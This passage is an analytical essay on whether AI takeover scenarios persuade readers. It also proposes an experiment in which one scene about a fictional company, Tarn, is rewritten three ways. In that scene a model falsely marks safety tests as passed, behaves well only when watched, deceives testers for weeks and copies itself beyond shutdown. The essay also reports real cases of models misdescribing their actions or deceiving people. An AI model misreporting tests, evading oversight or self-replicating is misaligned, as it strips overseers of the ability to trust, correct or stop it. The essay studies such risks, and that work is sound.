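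Two of the main disagreements between the sceptics and the concerned group were over how adequately society would respond to dangerous AI and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. They also disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans and how often it would develop dangerous goals. These disagreements reflected broader habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

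A scenario is an argument with many steps, so it suits people who are comfortable with long chains of reasoning much better than it suits sceptics, who distrust such reasoning. Portraying politicians more believably might have helped with the disagreement about society's response, but it wouldn't have removed that distrust.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. A scenario that ends in 2030 therefore covers the period they disagree about most.

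These estimates also depend heavily on the answer format. In another of the institute's surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction changed by a factor of about 750,000 depending on whether people answered with a percentage or with odds of one in some number. Eight weeks of debate had a tiny effect by comparison. Anyone measuring how a scenario changes people's estimates should ask the question in exactly the same form before and after.

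### How the forecasters did

The participants in both exercises had never seen *AI 2027*, and most of what they knew about AI came from systems far weaker than today's. The dates for some of their predictions have since passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

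Across all the questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The results therefore don't establish that the experts were also right about extinction. Someone who was wrong about how fast AI would learn mathematics could still be right that governments would stop it from killing anyone.

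Later forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

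Although some forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts of several test scores for the end of 2025 were close. Forecasters predicted that the best AI would score 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points higher than expected.

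By Todd's account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. A sceptic who called its timetable absurd in 2025 now has a good reason to take the scenario more seriously. But this credibility would come from its accuracy about the technology, and the scenario would be just as credible if its characters were unconvincing.

### Rating scenarios and grading the evidence

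Researchers have occasionally asked experts directly whether a scenario is realistic. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), eight researchers rated most of the five scenarios realistic and disagreed mainly about practical barriers.

Another approach is to stop asking people for their impressions and grade the experiments a scenario relies on. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October, did this for 19 studies. They first listed eight properties that writers about loss of control say a dangerous AI would need, such as the ability to deceive people strategically or to copy itself. Three of them then independently asked three questions about each study:

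- Did the test really measure the property, or could something else explain the result?
- Did it cover the whole property or only a part?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

The raters answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a majority of "caution" answers made it "weakly plausible" if the study had found the property and "weakly implausible" if it hadn't. A majority of "reasonable" answers would have made it "highly" plausible or implausible. The raters then combined the studies of each property, mainly according to whether the better evidence was for or against it.

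Six of the eight properties were graded weakly plausible: agency, strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted), goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training), persuasion and self-preservation. Autonomous replication was graded speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of itself and its situation, was graded weakly implausible. That last grade depends heavily on the scoring rules, and more generous rules could raise it to weakly plausible.

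Uuk and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean the quality and direction of the evidence, and they give no probabilities, so "weakly plausible" here doesn't mean unlikely. It is also separate from believability. A reader could find an AI that lies to its testers completely believable and still agree that the experiments showing it were artificial.

The grades were also low partly because researchers can't responsibly run some tests. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Letting an AI escape and copy itself across the internet would be the best proof that it can, but nobody should run that test. The studies also covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

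In the Pell story, the grades apply to the model that lies to its testers but not to the regulator who approves it. Uuk and colleagues deliberately left out "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions because they trust the AI or fear falling behind. Low-competence scenarios depend largely on such behaviour, so even perfect evidence about the eight properties would leave the least believable scenes in these scenarios ungraded.

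### What critics of *AI 2027* objected to

If unbelievable humans were the main obstacle, people who criticised *AI 2027* line by line should have complained about them most. The most systematic list is *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, by a software developer who enjoyed the scenario and called it one of the most realistic they had read. It contains 18 objections, six of them "core disagreements" and the rest "minor details". Sorted by subject, they look like this:

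| What the objection is about | Core | Minor | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's abilities or rate of progress | 3 | 1 | Being vastly smarter than people in every field is highly speculative. |
| How the software would work | 1 | 3 | An AI can't simply report that its own alignment succeeded. |
| How people and governments behave | 1 | 5 | The White House wouldn't set up a committee and hold a vote in a month. |
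| Competition between companies | 1 | 0 | Nothing explains why OpenBrain's lead is safe from smaller rivals. |
| Hardware and biology | 0 | 2 | Refitting every chip with tracking would take time. |
| The AI's strategy | 0 | 1 | It could have ignored the humans once they were harmless. |

Six of the 18 concern human behaviour, and five of those are minor. The core one is that OpenBrain's staff reorganise themselves around AI coding tools implausibly well while the company is hiring quickly. In the developer's experience, deciding what to build is what slows companies down.

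The developer's minor objections concern errors in different directions. The committee acts too fast, which makes the government too competent. The president asks an AI for foreign policy advice, which seemed too credulous for someone in Washington and too big a change of habit for a busy person in the middle of a term. The developer also thought that committee members with access to superhuman AI would use it to start businesses on the side. One added sentence could fix most of these problems, and the developer suggested fixes for several, such as making the committee nine people whom the president consults privately.

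*Review: AI 2027*, published by Inference Magazine in 2025, has a similar balance of objections. Most concern the pace of AI research, the supply of computing power and the revenue needed to pay for it. The reviewer argued that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, so hundreds of thousands of automated programmers would speed up research much less than they do in the scenario.

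In the race ending, American officials are "jubilant" at the chance to beat China decisively. The reviewer called this extremely unrealistic, because great powers fear anything that undermines nuclear deterrence, including the other side's fear of losing it. The reviewer also objected that every country except America and China has only a background role.

Marcus mainly argued that the whole chain of events was improbable, and Buterin that the scenario left out defences. So the published critics mostly concentrated on technology and probability. This may reflect who writes long reviews of AI forecasts as much as what puts readers off. A former diplomat who found the White House scenes silly, for example, may have stopped reading and written nothing about them.

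The technical objections have also become outdated faster than the objection about jubilant officials, which nobody can yet test. The Inference reviewer thought the scenario's forecast of about $100 billion in revenue for the leading company in 2027 rested on "very flimsy analysis". According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, whereas *AI 2027* had forecast $38 billion for the largest company.

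The reviewer also explained that the scenario wasn't frightening because its bad outcome depended on leaders acting irresponsibly. It would have seemed "much more dangerous if everyone had behaved defensibly" and things had still gone wrong. This is a problem for low-competence scenarios, because readers can believe every blunder and still conclude that the answer is to elect better people. But the reviewer found it hard to say what a responsible leader would do, since every option has sensible arguments against it. A writer could therefore give each official a decision that looked defensible at the time.

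### What officials did after seeing the story

US Vice President JD Vance is the best-known official to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", referring to Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed on the same podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

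By his own account, Vance read the scenario, and he was willing to discuss a pause, but this doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind. In February 2025, before it came out, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His later "I don't know" is softer, but he said it in a conversation with a columnist rather than a speech to foreign governments, so the difference in tone may reflect the occasion.

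Readers disagreed about what Vance's answer showed. One critic thought *AI 2027* had failed completely, because its thriller plot about China had left Vance thinking about the race. Another reader replied that Washington had worried about China for a decade, and that getting a vice president not to immediately dismiss a pause was a remarkable success for any piece of writing. China doesn't slow down in either ending of the scenario, so Vance's worry could have come from reading it closely, or he could have had it before he read the scenario.

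People who hope that stories will change policy often point to nuclear films, where there has been more time for evidence to come out. That evidence supports a smaller effect than the legends about these films suggest.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, drew about 100 million American viewers in November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had watched it at Camp David the month before. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed", and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. The entry is good evidence that the film affected his mood, but the conclusion he wrote down was compatible with his existing policy.

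In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning a whole class of nuclear missiles. Three things each explain the treaty better than the film does: Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before he saw it, a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow in the same month as the broadcast, and Gorbachev didn't take power until 1985. In the popular story that credits the film, Reagan sent its director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying it had led to the treaty, but Meyer has said that there was no such telegram.

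The evidence is stronger for *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983 in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan saw it on its opening weekend and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

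The directive exists, and Kaplan connects it to the president's question. But Willis Ware, a RAND engineer whom the screenwriters consulted, had already warned in 1967 that military computers could be broken into. Real break-ins also contributed. In the summer of 1983, the authorities caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and one of them testified to Congress that September.

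The film seems to have made a president ask a question that specialists had already answered. Vessey's staff could check whether outsiders could get into military computers. But if a president asked today whether something like *AI 2027* could happen, the answer would depend on whether one of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned experts or one of its sceptics did the checking.

The latest case is *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's film for Netflix, released in October 2025. Someone launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago, and the American interceptors fail to stop it. A character puts their chance of success at 61%. In an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed that figure and said its interceptors had hit their targets in 100% of tests for more than a decade. The film's writer, Noah Oppenheim, publicly disagreed.

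The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the agency was counting only its recent tests. The system has succeeded in a little over half of all its tests since 1999. Tests are also easier than a real attack, because the crews know that a test is coming. The film's documented effects are this memo and the public argument that followed. It is not known to have changed missile defence policy.

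Most of the officials in the film do their jobs well, and the disaster doesn't depend on anyone being a fool. The Pentagon's complaint was about a piece of equipment. This suggests that scenario writers may get an institution to respond to a story by including one precise, checkable number. But the response may address the number and not the larger question, which in the film is what a president should do with a few minutes to decide.

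### Other reasons people changed their minds

AI experts have changed their minds in recent years, but much of the change came before the best-known scenarios were published. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, found that the expected time until AI could match human performance fell by one to five decades between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the 14 months between the two surveys. *AI 2027* appeared a year and a half after the second. No experiment with a story has produced a shift nearly as large.

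People also influence each other's views. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thought this was most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest there was new information. If so, a scenario that convinces one respected researcher could have a large indirect effect that a survey of its readers would miss. That effect would also be very hard to separate from the effect of whatever else convinced the researcher.

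News about AI may also have changed officials' minds. By late 2026, an official who had never read a takeover scenario could have read about the email assistant that ignored Meta's director of alignment, the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had forced off the market, and an AI that invented online identities during a British government test to push malicious code on a real software maintainer. Officials who read *AI 2027* in 2025 saw the same news. If they are more worried now, the incidents are the simpler explanation, because they would also worry someone who hadn't read the scenario.

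The story might still have affected how readers interpreted the news. Some Shell managers weren't convinced by the company's scenarios until the oil embargo, but they had already learned from them what an embargo would mean for their refineries. AI scenarios could similarly help readers interpret incidents, and there is some evidence that people draw different conclusions from the same incident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters considered when governments would start restricting the release of AI models. Some took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that dangerous AI had arrived and that restrictions would come soon. Others thought that if companies were restraining themselves, governments would see less need to step in.

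## Rewriting one scene and measuring the difference

Nobody seems to have taken one scene from a takeover scenario, changed only how sensibly the person in it behaves, and measured how readers judge it. The short scene that follows shows how that could work. The scene is fictional, as are its company, Tarn, its chief executive, Colin Marsh, and its head of testing, Leena Rao.

> On Thursday morning, Leena Rao told Colin Marsh that the new model had marked 31 of its 400 safety tests as passed without running them. Marsh shrugged. "Every model has bugs," he said, and released it at noon. By the end of the month it had copied itself to thousands of computers outside the company, and nobody could switch it off.

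In this foolish version, readers learn nothing about Marsh except that he is careless, and Rao apparently goes back to her desk. Someone has probably behaved like this, but the scene gives a reader who doubts it no reasoning to argue with.

### What Marsh was thinking

To rewrite the scene, the writer works out what Marsh knew, what he wanted, what he feared, what he had the power to do, what the best case for release was, who objected, and why the objection failed. These answers would work for Tarn:

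1. Marsh knew that Rao's engineers had since run the 31 skipped tests by hand, and that the model had passed 29. The two failures were minor. The previous model had also misreported a few results and had caused no trouble.
2. He wanted Tarn to stay ahead, because he believed it was the most careful company in the industry.
3. He feared a rival's launch on Tuesday. He also feared another false alarm. In March, Rao had asked for a five-week delay over a fault that turned out to be harmless, and Tarn had lost its largest customer.
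4. He could release the model to everyone, release it to a few customers, wait six weeks, or send it to an outside laboratory. The choice was his, and the board's safety committee would review it later.
5. The best argument for release was that people had now checked the skipped tests, and that a small, closely watched release would teach Tarn more than six weeks in the laboratory.
6. Rao objected that the model had passed while people were watching, which was no guide to what it did when they weren't.
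7. Her objection failed because Tarn's rules banned a release only if the model scored above a danger threshold, and it had scored below.

The second answer is close to how the AI Futures Project guesses the heads of the leading AI companies think, though it may sound like self-flattery. The project suspects that they understand the danger and carry on "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil".

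The fourth answer follows a real arrangement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A chief executive who overrules the head of testing may therefore be following the rules. Under the framework, OpenAI also doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This rule works only if the company measures capability correctly, which it may not do if a model misreports its tests.

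Here is the explained version:

> Rao's note reached Marsh on Thursday. The new model had skipped 31 of its 400 safety tests and written "passed" beside all of them. Rao's engineers had since run the 31 by hand, and the model had passed 29.
>
> "So it's safe and it can't keep records," said Marsh. "Neither could the last one."
>
> "It passes when we're watching. I want six weeks to find out what it does when we aren't."
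>
> In March she had wanted five weeks, over nothing, and they had lost their largest customer. On Tuesday a rival would launch a model that, as far as Marsh could tell, hardly anyone had tested.
>
> "Its score is under the threshold," he said.
>
> "The score comes from the same 400 tests."
>
> Marsh had thought of that. He released the model to 200 customers instead of everyone, told his staff to log everything it did, and put Rao's objection on the agenda for the safety committee, which met on the 20th. By the end of the month the model had copied itself to thousands of computers outside the company, and nobody could switch it off.

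Marsh is still wrong, but a reader can now identify where he goes wrong. The writer can also test each reason by deleting it and asking whether Marsh would still release the model. He probably wouldn't without the false alarm in March, so that detail has to stay. The largest customer could become a medium-sized one without changing his decision.

### A real company that decided the other way

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a decision much like Marsh's and didn't release its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest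 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The cancellation became public a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

A reader who remembers this has good reason to doubt Marsh, though one case doesn't show that every company would hold back such a model. The writer can answer the doubt by showing how Tarn differs from OpenAI. Perhaps Tarn is smaller, has only one product and can't pay its staff through a delay.

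### A good decision that still ends badly

In the competent version, Marsh does what Rao asks.

> Marsh postponed the launch. He took the model away from Tarn's engineers and sent a copy to an outside laboratory, whose staff tested it for six weeks and marked every result themselves. They found nothing wrong, and neither did Rao. Marsh released the model to 200 customers and had his staff log everything it did. By the end of the month it had copied itself to thousands of computers outside the company, and nobody could switch it off.

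Taking the model away from the engineers matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use inside the company and release to customers as separate stages, each with its own protections. If Marsh cancelled the launch but his engineers kept using the model every day, he would have dealt only with release to customers.

The AI has to do much more in this version. It has to recognise that it is being tested, hide its behaviour for six weeks from experts who are looking for it, and then escape from a closely watched release. When Uuk and colleagues graded the experiments on such abilities, they also tried stricter and more generous scoring rules.

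| Ability the AI needs | Strict rules | Main rules | Generous rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

All three versions of the scene depend on replication, and the competent version also depends heavily on situational awareness, which has the least favourable grades. The writer can still set the story later than those experiments and give the AI more ability, as long as the story is explicit about this.

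Bad luck could replace some of this ability. A thief might steal the copy at the outside laboratory and run it without safeguards, so the AI wouldn't have to fool anyone for six weeks. The second copy exists only because Marsh made the good decision to ask for help, so its theft should also seem less arbitrary than a burglary at Tarn.

The three versions make different claims about the world:

| Version | About company heads | About other people | About the AI |
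|---|---|---|---|
| Foolish | Some ignore a clear warning for no reason. | Nobody stops them. | It can escape from an ordinary release. |
| Explained | Decent ones can talk themselves into a bad release. | They object, but the rules let the boss overrule them. | It can escape from a small release while staff log its work. |
| Competent | Some take a costly precaution. | Skilled testers do their jobs and still miss the fault. | It can also deceive experts for weeks, or a thief takes it. |

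A critic could refute the explained version's claim about other people by showing that boards usually stop such releases. To challenge the competent version, the critic would instead have to show that good testers catch this kind of deception.

### Complaints that reveal a fault

Readers of a draft often object to a scene that does have a problem but misidentify what the problem is, so it helps to know what their complaints usually mean.

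When a reader objects that "nobody would do that," one of the seven answers is generally missing or weak. The writer should ask the reader what Marsh ought to have done, then show Marsh considering that option and explain why he rejects it. If former executives who role-play Marsh keep refusing to do what he did, even after seeing all his reasons, the writer has to change his decision in the scene.

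A reader who asks "Why did nobody call the regulator?" has thought of an action before the characters did. The writer can have someone call and get no help, or have a lawyer explain why Tarn doesn't have to report the fault. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, mentions conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and a false test summary doesn't obviously belong on that list. One line from the lawyer is enough, provided the writer has checked the law. If the regulator would step in, showing that would make a better story.

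A reader who says a scene has too many coincidences may still find each event believable on its own. The usual fix is to give several failures a common cause and cut any failures that cause can't explain. A writer can also turn a coincidence into a choice. In the explained version, the safety committee happens to meet too late. If Marsh instead picks the launch date because the committee won't meet until the 20th, the timing is no longer a coincidence, and he is slightly more to blame.

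"The author wanted this ending" is the hardest complaint to fix, and it would be a fair one about the Tarn scene. Humanity loses control whether Marsh releases the model or waits six weeks, so if both versions belonged to the same scenario, his decision would make no difference. The writer can let the objection succeed and honestly work out what follows, which might be that the laboratory finds the fault and the takeover never starts. Otherwise, the writer should state openly that the AI would beat any company head, and defend that claim instead of Marsh's character.

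### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same kind of rewriting to a policy. It recommends that writers repeatedly ask what happens next as they describe the policy working.

Suppose a law requires a company to tell the regulator within a day when a model misreports a safety test. In the story where this law works, Tarn reports the 31 false passes on Thursday. The regulator then needs the power to stop a launch by Tuesday and someone who can read the test logs over the weekend. The proposal mentioned neither, so the writer has found two gaps in it.

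AI Futures also recommends asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. At Tarn they aren't, because if every false pass leads to a report and a delay, Marsh has a reason to stop Rao's team comparing the model's summaries with its logs. The law could therefore leave Tarn knowing less about its own model. The law would work better if outsiders made the comparison.

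*AI 2040* originally had a gap like this. The plan was for America and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but the team realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. They then added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

One reader of the AI Futures blog objected that the equilibrium question is useless for leaders such as Donald Trump, who in the reader's view act on ego or whim. The reply was that a plan can reasonably depend on a president acting irrationally in a particular way, if its author argues that he probably will. Another reader pointed out that every scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide and who can overrule whom, and that many policies fail because nobody has the authority the scenario gives them.

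Being able to write a story in which a policy succeeds is only a minimum standard. AI Futures compares such a story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which doesn't oblige anyone to award the contract. A determined writer can make almost any policy succeed by changing everything else in the story to suit it, so supporters of a modest policy should ask how far they had to depart from their usual expectations before the policy made a difference. AI Futures also admits that writing a scenario can make its writer overconfident.

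A department could also test the reporting law against the five futures from the Government Office for Science, which would be harder to skew in the law's favour than futures the department chose itself. The office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so it would make sense to use several.

### The missing experiment

To measure how the rewriting affects readers, researchers could randomly assign each person to read the foolish, explained or competent version. A fourth group would read something unrelated, so that researchers could tell whether any of the versions changed people's minds. All three versions should end with the same sentence and be about equally long, so the foolish one needs some harmless padding. Researchers should also write two or three other scenes in the same way, in case readers react to something peculiar about Marsh.

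The researchers would then ask three kinds of question:

- **Realism.** Would a real chief executive do what Marsh did? Could an AI do what this one did? Other questions could cover the remaining parts of perceived realism.
- **Probability.** How likely is it that, by 2035, an AI company will release a model it knows has misreported safety tests? How likely is an AI takeover by any route?
- **Support for action.** How much of a fixed budget should go to outside testing of AI models?

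Asking these questions separately avoids a problem in Field's survey, which asked experts whether they found a reading's arguments and evidence "plausible and convincing". Someone who found them plausible but unconvincing had no good way to answer.

Other experiments with stories suggest that the answers could easily diverge. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write about a future problem in their own lives with help from an AI, and compared them with people who read an expert's story on the same subject. One experiment was about cuts to science funding, and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites. Writing made the problem feel closer by almost the same amount in both, 0.36 and 0.38 of a standard deviation. But support for action rose by only 0.16 for science funding and by 0.54 for satellite security. Some of that gap may be because the researchers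 used different questions in the second experiment.

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), readers trusted stories based on lived experience more than stories based on opinions, but the lived-experience stories didn't directly change their positions. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), climate stories made people feel better about a future in which society acts, but were associated with lower estimates of the chance that it will. That finding was exploratory, but it is a good reason to ask about hopeful outcomes too.

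### How many readers it would take

The number of readers needed in each group depends on *d*, the smallest difference worth finding, in standard deviations:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from setting the power at 80%, which means the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a difference of 0.3, the formula gives 175 readers per version. A difference that size is modest. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one from the higher group would give the higher answer about 58% of the time.

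Comparing three pairs of versions increases the chance of a false alarm, and a standard correction for this raises the number of readers needed to about 233 per version. Some people will also read carelessly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested comprehension after each article and discarded 85 of 900 responses. At that rate, researchers who want 175 usable readers would need to recruit about 195.

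Even a difference of 0.3 may be optimistic. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two quite different activities, whereas this experiment changes one character's behaviour in a short scene. Detecting a difference as small as their 0.16 would take more than 600 readers per version. Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human-like or neutral language made little or no difference to readers' views. Articles warning about AI's dangers did make people more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the results for their views on whether humans might lose control were inconclusive.

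With 30 experts per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.72, which is larger than any effect on policy support that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. Getting 175 experts per version would be hard but possible. Field emailed 1,090 people and 87 got past the readings, so at the same rate three versions would take roughly 6,600 emails. Results from members of the public may not apply to experts, because in the science funding experiment Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost no effect on support among people who already knew the subject fairly well.

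The question about support must also leave room for answers to rise. At the Harvard event studied by Kestin and Soares, 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Asking people to divide a budget should work better, because they can only give more to AI risk by giving less to something else.

### What the results would mean

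If readers found the explained version more realistic than the foolish one but gave the same probabilities, the rewrite would have improved the story without changing what they expect to happen. That would still be useful to a writer whose readers keep giving up at Marsh's shrug.

If the explained version raised readers' estimates of the chance of a bad release but not of a takeover, they would be treating the scene as evidence about how companies behave. That might be reasonable, since the scene contains no new evidence that an AI could escape. It would be more worrying if both estimates rose, because a paragraph about a lost customer should hardly change anyone's view of how well AI can copy itself.

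Either version could raise or lower support for outside testing. Readers of the foolish version might want stricter rules, or they might only want Marsh fired. The competent version might persuade people that good managers aren't enough, or that nothing would help. If a version lowered support while raising estimates of the chance of takeover, a campaigner who used it would make readers more frightened and less willing to act.

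Finding no difference would be much more informative with the larger groups. With 175 readers per version and an observed difference of zero, the true difference would probably be within about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. With 30 experts per version, it could be as large as 0.5 standard deviations.

The most persuasive version might also be the least accurate. Even if the competent version did best on all three questions, it would still require the most capable AI, and readers' approval wouldn't make those capabilities any more likely. Readers also can't establish how often real company heads behave like Marsh. To find out, someone would have to count the models that failed this kind of test and see how many of them companies released anyway. OpenAI's cancelled launch belongs in that count, but OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a company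 that released its model would have even less reason to disclose the warning.
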